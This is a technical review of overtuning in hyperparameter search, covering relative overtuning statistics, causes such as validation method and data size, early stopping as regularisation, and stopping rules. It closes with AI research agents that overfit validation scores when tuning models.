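$$\text{relative overtuning}=\frac{\text{test}(\lambda^*_T)-\min_{t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_t)}{\text{test}(\lambda_1)-\min_{t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_t)}$$

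In the hypothetical search with five settings, the first setting had a test error of 33, the best leader 29 and the final leader 31. The search reduced test error by 4 and then lost 2 of that improvement, so its relative overtuning was 0.5. A value of 1 means the search lost the whole improvement, and a value above 1 means the final setting is worse than the first.

About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, the search chose a setting that did no better on test data than the first one it tried.

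These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved the test score by more than 0.001 over the first setting (accuracy runs from 0 to 1), so the denominator was zero or close to it. As a share of all runs, the 10% becomes about 6%, and the 40% with some overtuning becomes about 25%.

But the published figures cover only searches in which tuning could improve on the first setting. In some of the omitted runs, every setting may have performed alike, so tuning made no difference. In others, the first setting may have been better than every later leader, so switching away from it made the model worse. Depending on how many runs were of each kind, the share of all runs that ended no better than they began could be anywhere from 6% to about 45%.

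Relative overtuning can also exaggerate small losses. If the test error falls from 0.250 to 0.248 during a search and then rises back to 0.250, the relative overtuning is 1, although the error rose by only 0.2 percentage points.

FCNet had almost no overtuning, and LCBench and PD1 had very little. In TabRepo and the reshuffling collection, more than half the runs overtuned, and more than 15% of runs lost the whole improvement or more. The pooled 10% therefore depends on how many runs each collection contributed. The three collections with the longest searches had the least overtuning, so a long search is not enough to cause it.

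### Noise in the test scores

A recorded test score is an estimate from a finite sample, which probably makes overtuning look more common than it is. If a search has four successive leaders with the same true error, the last one will have the lowest measured test error only a quarter of the time, so 75% of such searches will appear to have overtuned. TabRepo tests each model on only a tenth of the dataset, so some of its apparent overtuning may be sampling noise.

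Fregonara and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 settings they chose on the test set scored about 0.1 percentage points higher on that test set than the settings they chose on validation data. On 2,000 images from a separate replication of the benchmark, the difference was within run-to-run noise. The apparent advantage seems to have come mostly from suiting the particular test images.

### Data size, resampling and learning algorithm

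To study the causes of overtuning, Schneider and colleagues used the reshuffling collection, which varies the conditions systematically. It combines four learning algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four ways of calculating the validation error. With ten datasets and ten repetitions of each combination, that makes 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. (They analysed the runs that redrew the validation splits during the search separately.)

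The learning algorithms were the elastic net, a neural network with narrowing layers, and XGBoost and CatBoost, two programs that add up the predictions of many small decision trees. The validation methods ranged from a single holdout split (80% training, 20% validation) to five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation.

One regression modelled the odds that a search had overtuned at all, which are the probability that it had divided by the probability that it hadn't. Another modelled the logarithm of relative overtuning in the searches where it was above zero. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds or the amount of relative overtuning changes. In the first regression, the coefficient for repeated cross-validation instead of holdout is −0.482, and e^(−0.482) is 0.62, so the odds are 38% lower with repeated cross-validation.

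Two further regressions modelled the optimism gap and the test regret after 500 settings. Test regret is the test error of the selected setting minus the lowest test error of any setting tried. It resembles the selection cost but excludes settings that the search never tried. The table gives the gap and the regret in hundredths of the performance measure (percentage points for accuracy).

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, where present | Gap | Test regret |
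|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five holdout splits instead of one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of holdout | × 0.75 | × 0.73 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Repeated cross-validation instead of holdout | × 0.62 | × 0.61 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 observations instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| 5,000 observations instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
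| XGBoost instead of elastic net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | × 5.0 | × 15 | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The first regression implies that a CatBoost search on a typical dataset of 500 observations, with holdout validation and accuracy as the measure, has a 72% chance of some overtuning, perhaps very slight, by the end. Repeated cross-validation lowers this to 62%, and having 5,000 observations as well lowers it to 46%.

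The harm to the model, measured by test regret, is smaller than the gap. With the elastic net under the same conditions, the estimated gap is 3.0 points and the test regret is 1.1. With CatBoost, they are 5.1 and 1.8. The true gap may be larger, because the test scores come from models refitted to all the tuning data, which usually lowers the test error.

CatBoost's relative overtuning is 15 times that of the elastic net, but its test regret is only 0.7 points higher, and the neural network's test regret is higher than CatBoost's. This may be because relative overtuning is measured as a share of the gain available from tuning. If most CatBoost settings perform about equally well, that gain is small, and even a small loss is a large share of it.

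Overtuning was more frequent but smaller with log loss or ROC AUC than with accuracy. Log loss, which penalises a classifier for giving the correct answer a low probability, raised the odds of overtuning by a quarter but more than halved its relative size. ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, doubled the odds and reduced the relative size by a fifth. This may be because accuracy changes in steps. With 100 validation examples, a configuration must classify at least one more example correctly to replace the current best, a gain of one percentage point, whereas a tiny improvement in log loss or ROC AUC is enough.

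The published standard errors are very small, mostly below 0.01 in the regressions for overtuning, but they probably overstate the precision because the regressions count each search many times, at different stages, and use only ten datasets. The regressions also omit interactions, so they can't show whether repeated cross-validation helps some algorithms more than others. Separate plots suggest it does. The more flexible algorithms overtuned substantially with holdout, and better validation removed much of that overtuning.

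### Search length

Let b be the share of the 500 settings that a search has tried. In the regression for the odds of overtuning, b adds

$$2.262\,b-1.495\,b^2$$

to the logarithm of the odds. This is highest at b = 2.262/(2 × 1.495) = 0.76, or about 380 settings, where the odds are 2.4 times their value at b = 0. Most of the rise comes early, since the factor is already 2.1 at the halfway point. It falls slightly to 2.2 at the end, but a quadratic curve has to turn down somewhere, so the data may really show a plateau.

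Where overtuning is present, its relative size rises by only about 20% over the whole search. One would expect the increase to level off, since the search selects the lowest of many noisy scores.

According to Schneider and colleagues, however, an earlier study by Fabris and Freitas (2019) found no significant correlation between the size of the gap and the number of search iterations. The study used Auto-sklearn, a program that chooses and tunes models automatically, on 17 datasets. Gaps were common on datasets with 1,000 or fewer observations.

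This null result is weak evidence that length doesn't matter. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, point out that Fabris and Freitas ran the program only once per dataset. The gap in a single run depends heavily on chance in how the validation data were split off. With 17 runs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level. Auto-sklearn's final model was also an ensemble of several good models, which tends to reduce the gap.

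### Bayesian optimisation and random search

Bayesian optimisation uses earlier validation scores to choose which hyperparameters to try next, so it can widen the gap between validation and test error in a way that random search cannot. Schröder and colleagues call this adaptive overfitting. They distinguish it from selection-based overfitting, which comes from picking the best of many noisy scores and affects both methods.

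To tell the two apart, they recorded the validation and test scores of every setting, including those that never had the best validation score so far. For each iteration, they averaged the gap between the proposed setting's validation and test scores over 100 repetitions of the search. A random proposal does not depend on the validation data, so its expected gap is zero at every iteration. If the average gap grows as the search goes on, the optimiser must be adapting to the validation data.

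The experiment used 48 classification and 16 regression datasets, with 250 settings per search. For datasets with more than 3,000 observations, the training set had 1,000 observations and the validation split had 500. The searches covered whole pipelines, including how to fill in missing values, which variables to keep and which of 17 classifiers or 15 regression methods to use. Schröder and colleagues trained 6.6 million pipelines in total.

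One example is the dataset *adult*, which has 48,842 observations. The first proposals from Bayesian optimisation had no gap on average, whereas the last ones had a gap of about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. The selected setting had a gap of 2.2 points. The effects of adaptation and selection don't simply add up, but these figures suggest that selection contributed more. With ten-fold cross-validation, the gap was 0.5 points for the last proposals and 1.3 points for the selected setting.

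The proposals' gap grew significantly on 25 of the 29 binary classification datasets and 16 of the 19 with more than two classes, but on only three of the 16 regression datasets. At the end of the search, the selected setting's gap averaged 3.3 points on the binary datasets and 2.9 on the others, with a median of 2.3 for both.

The optimisers still differed with larger validation splits. On *adult*, the gap for Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times that for random search with 100 validation observations, and 3.3 times with 5,000. The ratio rose because the gap for random search shrank faster. Bayesian optimisation still found models with better test performance.

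This agrees with Feng and Simon's second explanation. Both methods searched the same space for the same number of trials, and the one that lowered validation error further had the larger gap. It also found the better model, as gradient descent did in Feng and Simon's simulations.

In the reshuffling collection, Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC3, using ROC AUC and 250 settings. The odds of overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3 than with random search, but when the Bayesian searches did overtune, the relative size was about a quarter smaller. The gap between validation and test scores was 0.4 points larger with SMAC3 and 0.2 points larger with HEBO, though not significantly so for HEBO.

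Compared with random search, test regret was 0.2 points lower with HEBO and about the same with SMAC3. Test regret compares each search only with the best setting it tried, so the lower value doesn't by itself mean that HEBO found better models.

Adaptive overfitting may matter less in some search spaces. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared several optimisers over 200 iterations and found little of it. Validation and test regret fell together, with only small gaps late in the search. When the optimisers tuned hyperparameters without also choosing an algorithm, both stopped improving at the same time, which the paper attributes to the limited search space.

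### Tuned models against default settings

Stored searches can also show whether tuning improved on the default settings. In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) tuned 21 kinds of model on up to 94 biomedical datasets. They included the default setting among the candidates, so tuning replaced it only when another setting had a better validation score.

The tuned model had the better test score in 69% of 1,889 pairs of model and dataset, the default did in 24%, and the rest were ties. The 24% is well above the 10% of searches that Schneider and colleagues found to end no better than they began, but the biomedical comparison is a harder test of tuning. A default is usually a sensible choice, whereas most of the searches in the seven collections began with a random setting. The biomedical comparison also keeps the pairs in which there was little to gain from tuning.

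Tuning helped some models much more than others. For support vector machines, an older type of classifier, tuning improved the test score over the default on 87 of 93 datasets. For TabPFNv2.5, a neural network pretrained for tabular data, it improved the score on 34 of 80 datasets and worsened it on 37. When tuning lowered ROC AUC, the median loss was 1.1 points and the largest was 24.4.

Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues also replayed the searches with different limits on the number of trials. Raising the limit from 25 to 100 improved the validation score but worsened the test score in 26% of pairs. The figure was 29% when they raised it to 200, so the second hundred trials made little difference. However, about a third of the searches never reached 200 trials because they ran out of time or settings to try.

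### Fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a specific task. In the bachelor's thesis *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) ran 480 hyperparameter searches for fine-tuning four models with 2 to 33 million weights. Each search tried 30 settings of six hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the training data.

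One task, judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive, had 8,980 validation examples. After 30 trials, its average gap was 0.2 percentage points and its overtuning was 0.04. The other task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, had 1,257 validation examples, a gap of just under 0.9 points and overtuning of 0.28. It also had much less training data, so validation set size may not explain the whole difference.

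Agbaria measured validation accuracy five times in each pass through the training data and kept the best score from each trial. Trials ran for two to five passes, so each search of 30 trials chose from 300 to 750 scores, although scores from the same training run are closely related.

Agbaria found both a larger gap and more overtuning with Bayesian optimisation than with random search. Agbaria notes that the overtuning result seems to conflict with Schneider and colleagues, who found smaller overtuning with Bayesian optimisation, but the two studies measured overtuning differently. Agbaria averaged the loss in accuracy over all searches, while Schneider and colleagues divided it by the improvement and considered only searches that had overtuned. A Bayesian search that finds a larger improvement can lose more accuracy and still have a smaller relative loss. Agbaria's result is also tentative,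 because the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical test.

Fregonara and colleagues fine-tuned somewhat larger models, with 12 to 142 million weights, on three language tasks. Choosing the setting on the test set instead of the validation data raised test accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on the task with 2,767 examples in total, 1.3 points on the one with 4,076 and 0.6 points on the one with 9,594. This difference, the test regret, probably exaggerates the harm from choosing on validation data, because the setting that scores best on the test set does so partly by luck.

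All these models are tiny by current standards. The results show that the gap and overtuning occur in fine-tuning, but not how large they are for models with billions of weights.

### The number of hyperparameters

None of these studies varied the number of hyperparameters while keeping everything else the same. The number changes with the learning algorithm, and so do the flexibility of the fitted models and their sensitivity to each setting. CatBoost searches usually cover more hyperparameters than the elastic net's two penalty parameters, but CatBoost also fits far more complex models, so its fivefold odds of overtuning cannot be attributed to the number of hyperparameters. Schneider and colleagues did not include that number in their regressions.

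Comparing the studies doesn't help much either. PD1 has four hyperparameters and shows little overtuning, and Agbaria's searches tuned six and had small gaps. The pipelines in Schröder and colleagues' experiment had larger gaps and a much bigger search space, with 9,792 possible combinations of components for classification before any of their hyperparameters were tuned. But the studies also differ in their data, models and validation splits, any of which could account for the results.

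*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026), a study of drug molecules that make cells break down particular proteins, describes a search over 21 hyperparameters that found a setting with a ROC AUC of 0.764. When the researchers evaluated that setting again with five random seeds, its ROC AUC averaged 0.603. The search had used only one seed per trial, so the drop could be largely due to a lucky seed, which might also have happened in a search over two hyperparameters.

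Random search is also a poor test of Feng and Simon's first explanation, because when there are many hyperparameters, even the best of 500 random settings may have a validation error far above the minimum. The number of trials and the spread of their errors can then affect how over-optimistic the validation error is more than the number of hyperparameters does.

The recorded data in FCNet could still provide a cleaner test, because they cover every combination of the listed hyperparameter values. An analyst could hold some hyperparameters fixed, replay searches over the rest, and compare them with equally long searches over the full grid. The data, the type of model and the validation split would stay the same, and the analyst could measure the gap and the test regret for each number of free hyperparameters.

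## Whether stopping the search early acts as a regulariser

Feng and Simon's second explanation for the gap was that Nelder-Mead and Spearmint did not reach the lowest validation error, which limited overfitting much as early stopping does. Schröder and colleagues found a larger gap with the method that lowered validation error further, but they compared two different methods. A proper test would stop the same search earlier and measure how the gap changes.

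### Stopping the training and stopping the search

Early stopping usually refers to training. The analyst measures the model's validation error after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest error. Feng and Simon's argument is about the hyperparameter search, in which the analyst trains each model fully but stops trying new settings early.

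During training, the weights fit the training data, so a rise in validation error can reveal overfitting and show when to stop. A rule for stopping the search needs some other signal, because the validation error of the best setting found so far can only fall or stay the same.

A training stopping point chosen on validation data is itself a tuned hyperparameter, and choosing it adds its own bias to the validation estimate. Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Amplified Early Stopping Bias*, chose the stopping point during cross-validation and obtained ROC AUC estimates above 90% on random data, where the true value is 50%. The overestimation grew with network depth and was especially severe on small datasets.

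That bias is very large for one extra choice. With ten positive and ten negative validation examples, the ROC AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of about 13 points, so the best of 100 independent scores would average about 83%. Scores from neighbouring epochs are correlated, which should reduce the bias. Choosing one epoch therefore doesn't easily explain an estimate above 90% unless the validation folds are even smaller.

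A larger validation set makes the stopping decision more reliable but leaves less data for training. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, avoid this trade-off with a rule that uses only the slopes of the training error. For each weight, they divide the squared slope by its sampling variance, and they stop training when the average of these ratios falls below one, which is when the slopes are about the size that sampling noise alone would produce. When they trained a logistic regression on a breast cancer dataset, the validation error fell throughout and so gave no stopping point, but their rule did.

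Stopping training early can also make a model worse. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) turns early stopping off by default for neural networks, partly because hyperparameter choices would otherwise depend on two validation measures. In a check on one dataset, training for a fixed 300 epochs generally gave better predictions than early stopping for both networks tested.

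### Degrees of freedom after a few steps

For a gradient search over hyperparameters, the linear approximation shows exactly what stopping does. The axes can be rotated so that each one changes the validation predictions in its own independent direction. Along one axis, let the search start at 0 and let *m* be the position with the lowest validation error. If half the total squared validation error has curvature *h* along this axis, its slope at position *a* is h(a − m). A gradient step of size η moves the search from *a* to a − ηh(a − m), which multiplies the remaining distance to *m* by 1 − ηh. After *t* steps the search has reached

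$$a_t=\big[1-(1-\eta h)^t\big]\,m$$

The position *m* depends on the noise in the validation responses. A complete search follows all of that noise and uses one degree of freedom per direction. A stopped search follows only the fraction in square brackets, so with J directions

$$\mathrm{df}_t=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big[1-(1-\eta h_j)^t\big]$$

Suppose there are eight directions with curvatures 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/128, and the step size is 1. The middle column of the table gives the fraction fitted after four steps. The last column is for a ridge penalty, explained below.

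| Curvature | Four gradient steps | Ridge penalty, κ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1/2 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 1/4 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1/8 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 1/16 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1/32 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1/64 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1/128 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Degrees of freedom | 3.5 | 2.7 |

After four steps, the search has used about 3.5 degrees of freedom, compared with eight at the minimum. It has used 2.0 after one step, 5.3 after 16, 6.9 after 64 and 7.8 after 256. The expected gap is proportional to the degrees of freedom, so with 200 validation observations it is 0.035σ² after four steps and 0.08σ² at the minimum.

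Feng and Simon's second explanation is therefore correct in this setting. Two gradient searches over the same eight hyperparameters can have very different gaps, with the larger gap in the search that runs longer.

### Comparison with a ridge penalty

An analyst could instead search to the end but add a penalty of ½κa² for moving away from the starting values. The minimum along each axis is then where h(a − m) + κa = 0, so the search covers a fraction h/(h + κ) of the distance to *m*. If κ = 1/(ηt), *t* gradient steps cover nearly the same fraction in directions of low curvature, where both fractions are roughly ηht. Stopping after four steps of size 1 is therefore similar to using a ridge penalty with κ = 1/4.

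Early stopping and the ridge penalty differ more in directions of high curvature. For a curvature of 1/2, sixteen gradient steps leave 0.0015% of the distance to the best value remaining, whereas the matching penalty of 1/16 leaves 11%. The ridge penalty shrinks the estimate even where the data clearly indicate the best value.

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), whom Feng and Simon cite on early stopping, studied gradient descent for regression, where the number of steps acts as the penalty parameter. Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, cite the same work on saturation, a weakness of penalties in which the bias from the penalty comes to dominate the error and keeps the estimate from benefiting fully when the problem is easy.

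Zhao and colleagues used early stopping to avoid this bias when fitting a regression with few relevant variables. They wrote each weight as the product of two numbers, started both near zero and ran gradient descent without a penalty. The gradient for each number is multiplied by the other number, so weights near zero change slowly at first. Under suitable conditions, the weights of relevant variables then grow exponentially while those of irrelevant variables stay small, and stopping at the right time leaves the latter close to zero.

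If all *s* relevant weights are large, the estimation error is of order √(s/n), compared with √(s log p/n) for the lasso with *p* variables. With 1,000 variables, the lasso's error is about 2.6 times as large, ignoring constants. The number of steps still needs tuning. The method also relies on a good starting point, since most of the true weights are zero.

### When the best setting is far from the start

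The ridge comparison also shows what stopping can cost. Let *d* be the distance along one axis from the starting predictions to the best ones, and *f* the fraction that the search covers. The expected addition to the total squared error on new responses is

$$(1-f)^2d^2+f^2\sigma^2$$

The first term is the error from not going far enough, and the second is the error from fitting noise. A complete search has *f* = 1, so its error is σ² per direction, however far away it started.

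The table applies this to the eight directions above, with 200 validation observations and an oracle risk of 1.5σ². It gives the error on new responses as a multiple of σ².

| Distance to the best setting, per direction | At the start | After four steps | At the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.500 | 1.513 | 1.540 |
| σ | 1.540 | 1.531 | 1.540 |
| 3σ | 1.860 | 1.677 | 1.540 |

Stopping after four steps improves the model slightly in the first two rows but makes it clearly worse in the third. The expected gap at that point is 0.035σ² in all three rows, because it depends only on how much of the noise the search has fitted. A smaller gap therefore does not show that stopping improved the model.

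A gradient search also fits the directions of high curvature first, whether or not they matter most for error on new data. A single stopping time can therefore be too late for some directions and too early for others. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) describes a similar problem in training, where each layer of a two-layer network has its own trade-off between bias and variance. In a five-layer network, adjusting the step sizes of different layers significantly improved the results of early stopping. In a hyperparameter search, using log λ instead of λ changes the curvatures, and so changes which penalties a short search will fit.

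### Testing the explanation on Nelder-Mead and Spearmint

In Feng and Simon's simulations, Nelder-Mead behaved much like a gradient search stopped early. On the sparse group lasso with 31 penalties, its gap was 1.7, compared with 20.0 for gradient descent. If we use the best model's error, 38.9, in place of the noise variance, these gaps correspond to about 0.6 and 8 degrees of freedom, respectively.

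In the additive model, the reported roughness penalties stayed close to 1, their value at one of the two starting points. The shared penalty also barely moved from its value of 10 at that starting point, finishing at 9.76 on average.

Staying near the start kept the gap small but didn't give a good model. On the sparse group lasso, Nelder-Mead's test error was 49.5, compared with 38.9 for gradient descent. This resembles the last row of the table above, where the best setting is far from the start and stopping early does more harm than good.

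Spearmint does not fit the explanation. Its validation error was higher than gradient descent's, but its gap was also larger (27.3 against 20.0 for the sparse group lasso, and 6.1 against 2.2 for the additive model).

On the additive model, Nelder-Mead and Spearmint ended with almost the same average validation error, 27.94 and 27.91, both about four points short of gradient descent, yet their gaps were 0.8 and 6.1. That difference is about two standard errors if the averages vary independently, so it could partly be chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shortfall determines the gap.

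Even in the linear approximation, the validation error a search reaches doesn't determine how many degrees of freedom it has used. Along one axis, a search that covers 10% of the distance to the minimum has the same validation error as one that overshoots to 190%, but the first uses 0.1 degrees of freedom and the second uses 1.9.

Spearmint's gap is probably larger because it spreads its trials over the whole allowed range, rather than staying close to a starting point, and returns the one with the lowest validation error. For the sparse group lasso, if the errors are normal, the validation error of a model with a true error of 53 has a standard error of roughly 14 on 30 observations. The lowest of 100 independent scores from equally good models would then be about 34 points too low. A correlation of about 0.4 between the scores would reduce this to roughly the observed 27. Nelder-Mead also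 made 100 fits, but most of its settings were presumably so similar that their scores were highly correlated.

Spearmint's chosen penalties were also very different. In the additive model, its shared penalty averaged 0.026 over thirty runs, and the four reported roughness penalties averaged between 0.003 and 0.02. Penalties cannot be negative, so no run chose a shared penalty above 0.78. On average, Spearmint sensibly gave the fast wave the lightest roughness penalty and the straight line the heaviest, but all four were far lighter than gradient descent's. Feng and Simon remarked that these values did not seem appropriate for the problem.

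An incomplete search therefore acts as a regulariser only if it keeps the result near a sensible starting point. This may have helped gradient descent, since most of its reported penalties in the additive model also finished near their starting values. Feng and Simon did not measure how far from the true minimum gradient descent stopped.

A cleaner test is to record the validation and test errors at every step of one gradient search. Cawley and Talbot did this with three hyperparameters and found that test error rose late in the search, though only slightly on average.

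### Stability and the number of search steps

Stability theory is another way to study search length, and it does not need the linear approximation. A procedure is uniformly stable if replacing any one observation changes its error on any example by at most a small amount β. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff introduced this approach in 2002 and showed that stability limits the expected generalisation gap. *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to hyperparameter tuning, where the gap is between validation error and error on new data.

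A simple version of the argument shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose the same gradient search is run twice from the same starting values, but with one of the n_V validation observations replaced in the second run. If changing the hyperparameters by one unit never changes the error on a single example by more than L, replacing one observation changes the average slope by at most 2L/n_V. Each step of size η can therefore add at most 2ηL/n_V to the distance between the two runs.

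If the validation error is convex in the hyperparameters and the steps are small enough, nothing else pushes the runs apart. After *t* steps the hyperparameters differ by at most 2ηLt/n_V, and the error on any example differs by at most L times as much:

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2\eta L^2\,t}{n_V}$$

Twice as many steps double this limit, and twice as many validation observations halve it.

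Validation error often isn't convex in the penalties, and Feng and Simon found that it had several local minima. Without convexity, each step can also multiply the existing distance by up to 1 + ηγ, where γ is the largest curvature, so the limit on that distance grows exponentially with *t*. If ηγ is 0.1, the limit after 40 steps is about 11 times the limit in the convex case.

These upper limits can be very loose. In the example with eight directions, the same kind of reasoning replaces each fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^t with the larger quantity ηht. After one step, both totals are 2.0 degrees of freedom. After 256 steps, the limit is 510, while the actual total is 7.8 and can never exceed eight. The theory therefore explains why the gap is small after a short search, but it doesn't show that the gap becomes large if the search continues.

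Later work has extended the approach. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) covers nested optimisation in general, including hyperparameter tuning. *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses an average measure of stability and covers a wider range of gradient-based algorithms when the noise is low.

The argument depends on a common starting point and small steps, so it doesn't apply to Spearmint. When a search returns the best of 100 scattered trials, replacing one validation observation can change which trial scores best, and the selected hyperparameters may change a lot.

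### A stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation

Researchers have nevertheless developed and tested stopping rules most directly for Bayesian optimisation. In *Overfitting in Bayesian Optimization*, Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule, applied after each new trial, that stops the search when the largest plausible improvement in validation error is smaller than the uncertainty in that error.

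1. Measure the new setting's error by ten-fold cross-validation, and update the statistical model of how validation error depends on the hyperparameters. For every setting, this model gives a predicted error and a standard deviation.
2. Calculate a cautious estimate of the best error so far. For each setting already tried, add a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted error, and take the lowest result.
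3. Calculate an optimistic estimate of the best possible error. For every allowed setting, subtract the same multiple from the predicted error, and take the lowest result.
4. Subtract the optimistic estimate from the cautious one. The difference is the largest improvement that still seems plausible.
5. Estimate the standard error of the leading setting's cross-validation error. Multiply the variance between its ten fold errors by 1/10 + 1/9, or about 0.21, and take the square root. The 1/9 is the ratio of validation to training data, and it allows for the overlap between the training sets.
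6. Stop if the plausible improvement is smaller than this standard error.

Suppose the best configuration's errors on the ten folds have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The threshold is then √0.21 × 4, or about 1.8 points. If the cautious estimate is 21.5% and the optimistic one is 19.0%, the search could still gain 2.5 points, which is above the threshold, so it continues. Once the estimates narrow to 21.0% and 19.5%, the possible gain is 1.5 points and the search stops.

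Makarova and colleagues tested the rule on 19 datasets with between 1,744 and 10,991 observations. They tuned a linear model, a random forest and XGBoost, with 200 trials per search and ten repetitions. They did not let a search stop in its first 20 trials. On one dataset, the linear model's average test error rose during the search even though the cross-validation error had settled.

They also tried a simpler rule that stops after a fixed number of trials without improvement. This is risky because the search can go more than 100 trials before it finds a better setting. The table compares both rules with running all 200 trials. A positive change means that stopping early lowered the test error.

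| Model | Hyperparameters | Change in test error, new rule | Time saved | Change in test error, 50 trials without improvement | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 3 | +0.3% | 37% | +0.4% | 71% |
| Random forest | 3 | −0.1% | 21% | −2.3% | 72% |
| XGBoost | 9 | −0.4% | 25% | −2.9% | 72% |
| XGBoost | 3 | 0.0% | 25% | −1.0% | 70% |

The new rule saved between a fifth and just over a third of the computing time with almost no change in test error. It did very little as a regulariser. The 0.3% gain for the linear model is no larger than its standard error, even if all 190 searches are treated as independent.

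More aggressive stopping saved more time but usually reduced accuracy. Makarova and colleagues raised the factor in their rule from 0.21 to 0.5, which makes the threshold about 1.5 times as high. For random forests, the time saved rose from 21% to 57%, and the change in test error went from −0.1% to −0.9%.

The rule also depends on a good statistical model of the validation error. For XGBoost with nine hyperparameters, the estimate of the plausible improvement was unsatisfactory, but it improved when they tuned only three. They concluded that the rule works best with few hyperparameters, but the problem that concerned Feng and Simon is most severe with many.

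Schneider and colleagues report that a 2022 version of the work reached a similar conclusion, finding that stopping early reduced computation but slightly worsened test performance. They also describe a different stopping rule by Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), which saved time but did not consistently prevent overtuning.

### Re-analysis of the stopping rule

Schneider and colleagues tested the stopping rule of Makarova and colleagues on the datasets from the reshuffling collection. They ran the Bayesian optimiser HEBO with the rule and compared it with the recorded HEBO searches of 250 trials. All the searches used five-fold cross-validation, because the rule needs several folds to estimate the noise, and ROC AUC, because the collection's Bayesian searches tracked only that measure.

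The rule lowered the odds of any overtuning by 42%. For a typical dataset of 500 observations, the chance of overtuning estimated from the regression falls from 80% to 69% with CatBoost and from 41% to 29% with the elastic net. Where overtuning still occurred, its relative size was 24% smaller (95% confidence interval about 10% to 36%).

Less overtuning doesn't necessarily mean a better model. A search that stops sooner has fewer earlier incumbents that could outperform its final choice, so some reduction in overtuning is almost automatic.

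Schneider and colleagues therefore also compared the test performance of the final models. Stopping early made the final model worse nearly as often as it made it better, and most differences were close to zero. When the rule reduced overtuning, the final model tended to be better. In other cases, the rule stopped the search before it reached a better setting, which made the model worse without reducing overtuning.

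They suggest several reasons for the modest effect. Early stopping had little overtuning left to prevent, because cross-validation had already made it mild and HEBO overtuned less than random search to begin with. The threshold may also be unreliable, because no unbiased estimator exists for the variance of a cross-validation error.

The design of the rule probably limits its effect too. It stops the search only when the remaining improvement is smaller than the noise. By then, the leading settings are likely to have similar true errors, so stopping rather than continuing makes little difference to the final model's test error.

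Stopping early also restrains a search that returns the best of many scattered trials less than it restrains a gradient search. If the candidates are equally good and their scores independent, stopping after 100 trials instead of 200 shrinks the expected gap by only 9%. In the gradient example with eight directions, stopping after four steps instead of eight cuts the degrees of freedom by 20%, from 4.4 to 3.5. Stopping early keeps the gradient search closer to its starting values too, which helps if they were sensible.

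## Experiments with AI agents that tune models against a validation score

In the searches described so far, a person listed the hyperparameters in advance. AI research agents work without such a list. An agent is a language model that writes a training script, runs it, reads the validation score, and then repeatedly edits and reruns the script to try to improve the score. One edit may change the learning rate, and the next may replace a neural network with decision trees, which have different hyperparameters. The number of tunable choices, *J*, therefore changes during the search.

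*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. The agent stores each script it writes and that script's score. It first drafts a few scripts, then either debugs one that crashed or improves one that works, for example by adding a feature or changing the training schedule. Each script calculates its own score, which is the average from five-fold cross-validation. A greedy agent always works on the script with the best score so far, while agents that use tree search or evolution also develop some weaker ones. At the end, the agent submits the script with the best validation score.

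An AI agent that tunes a model against a validation score uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, so it is prone to adaptive overfitting, like Bayesian optimisation. If the agent tries 200 scripts on 5,000 validation examples, the worst-case bias is about 20 percentage points, compared with about 3 points if the scripts are fixed in advance. Both figures ignore constants.

### Choosing the submission by validation score

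Toledo and colleagues tested their agents on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU, and an attempt succeeded if its test score would have won a medal. For one greedy agent, AIDE, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising over the 24 hours, while the true medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

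To measure the effect of selecting by validation score, Toledo and colleagues instead chose each final submission by its test score, from among the scripts the agent had already written. The medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. Under the normal rules, their best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts.

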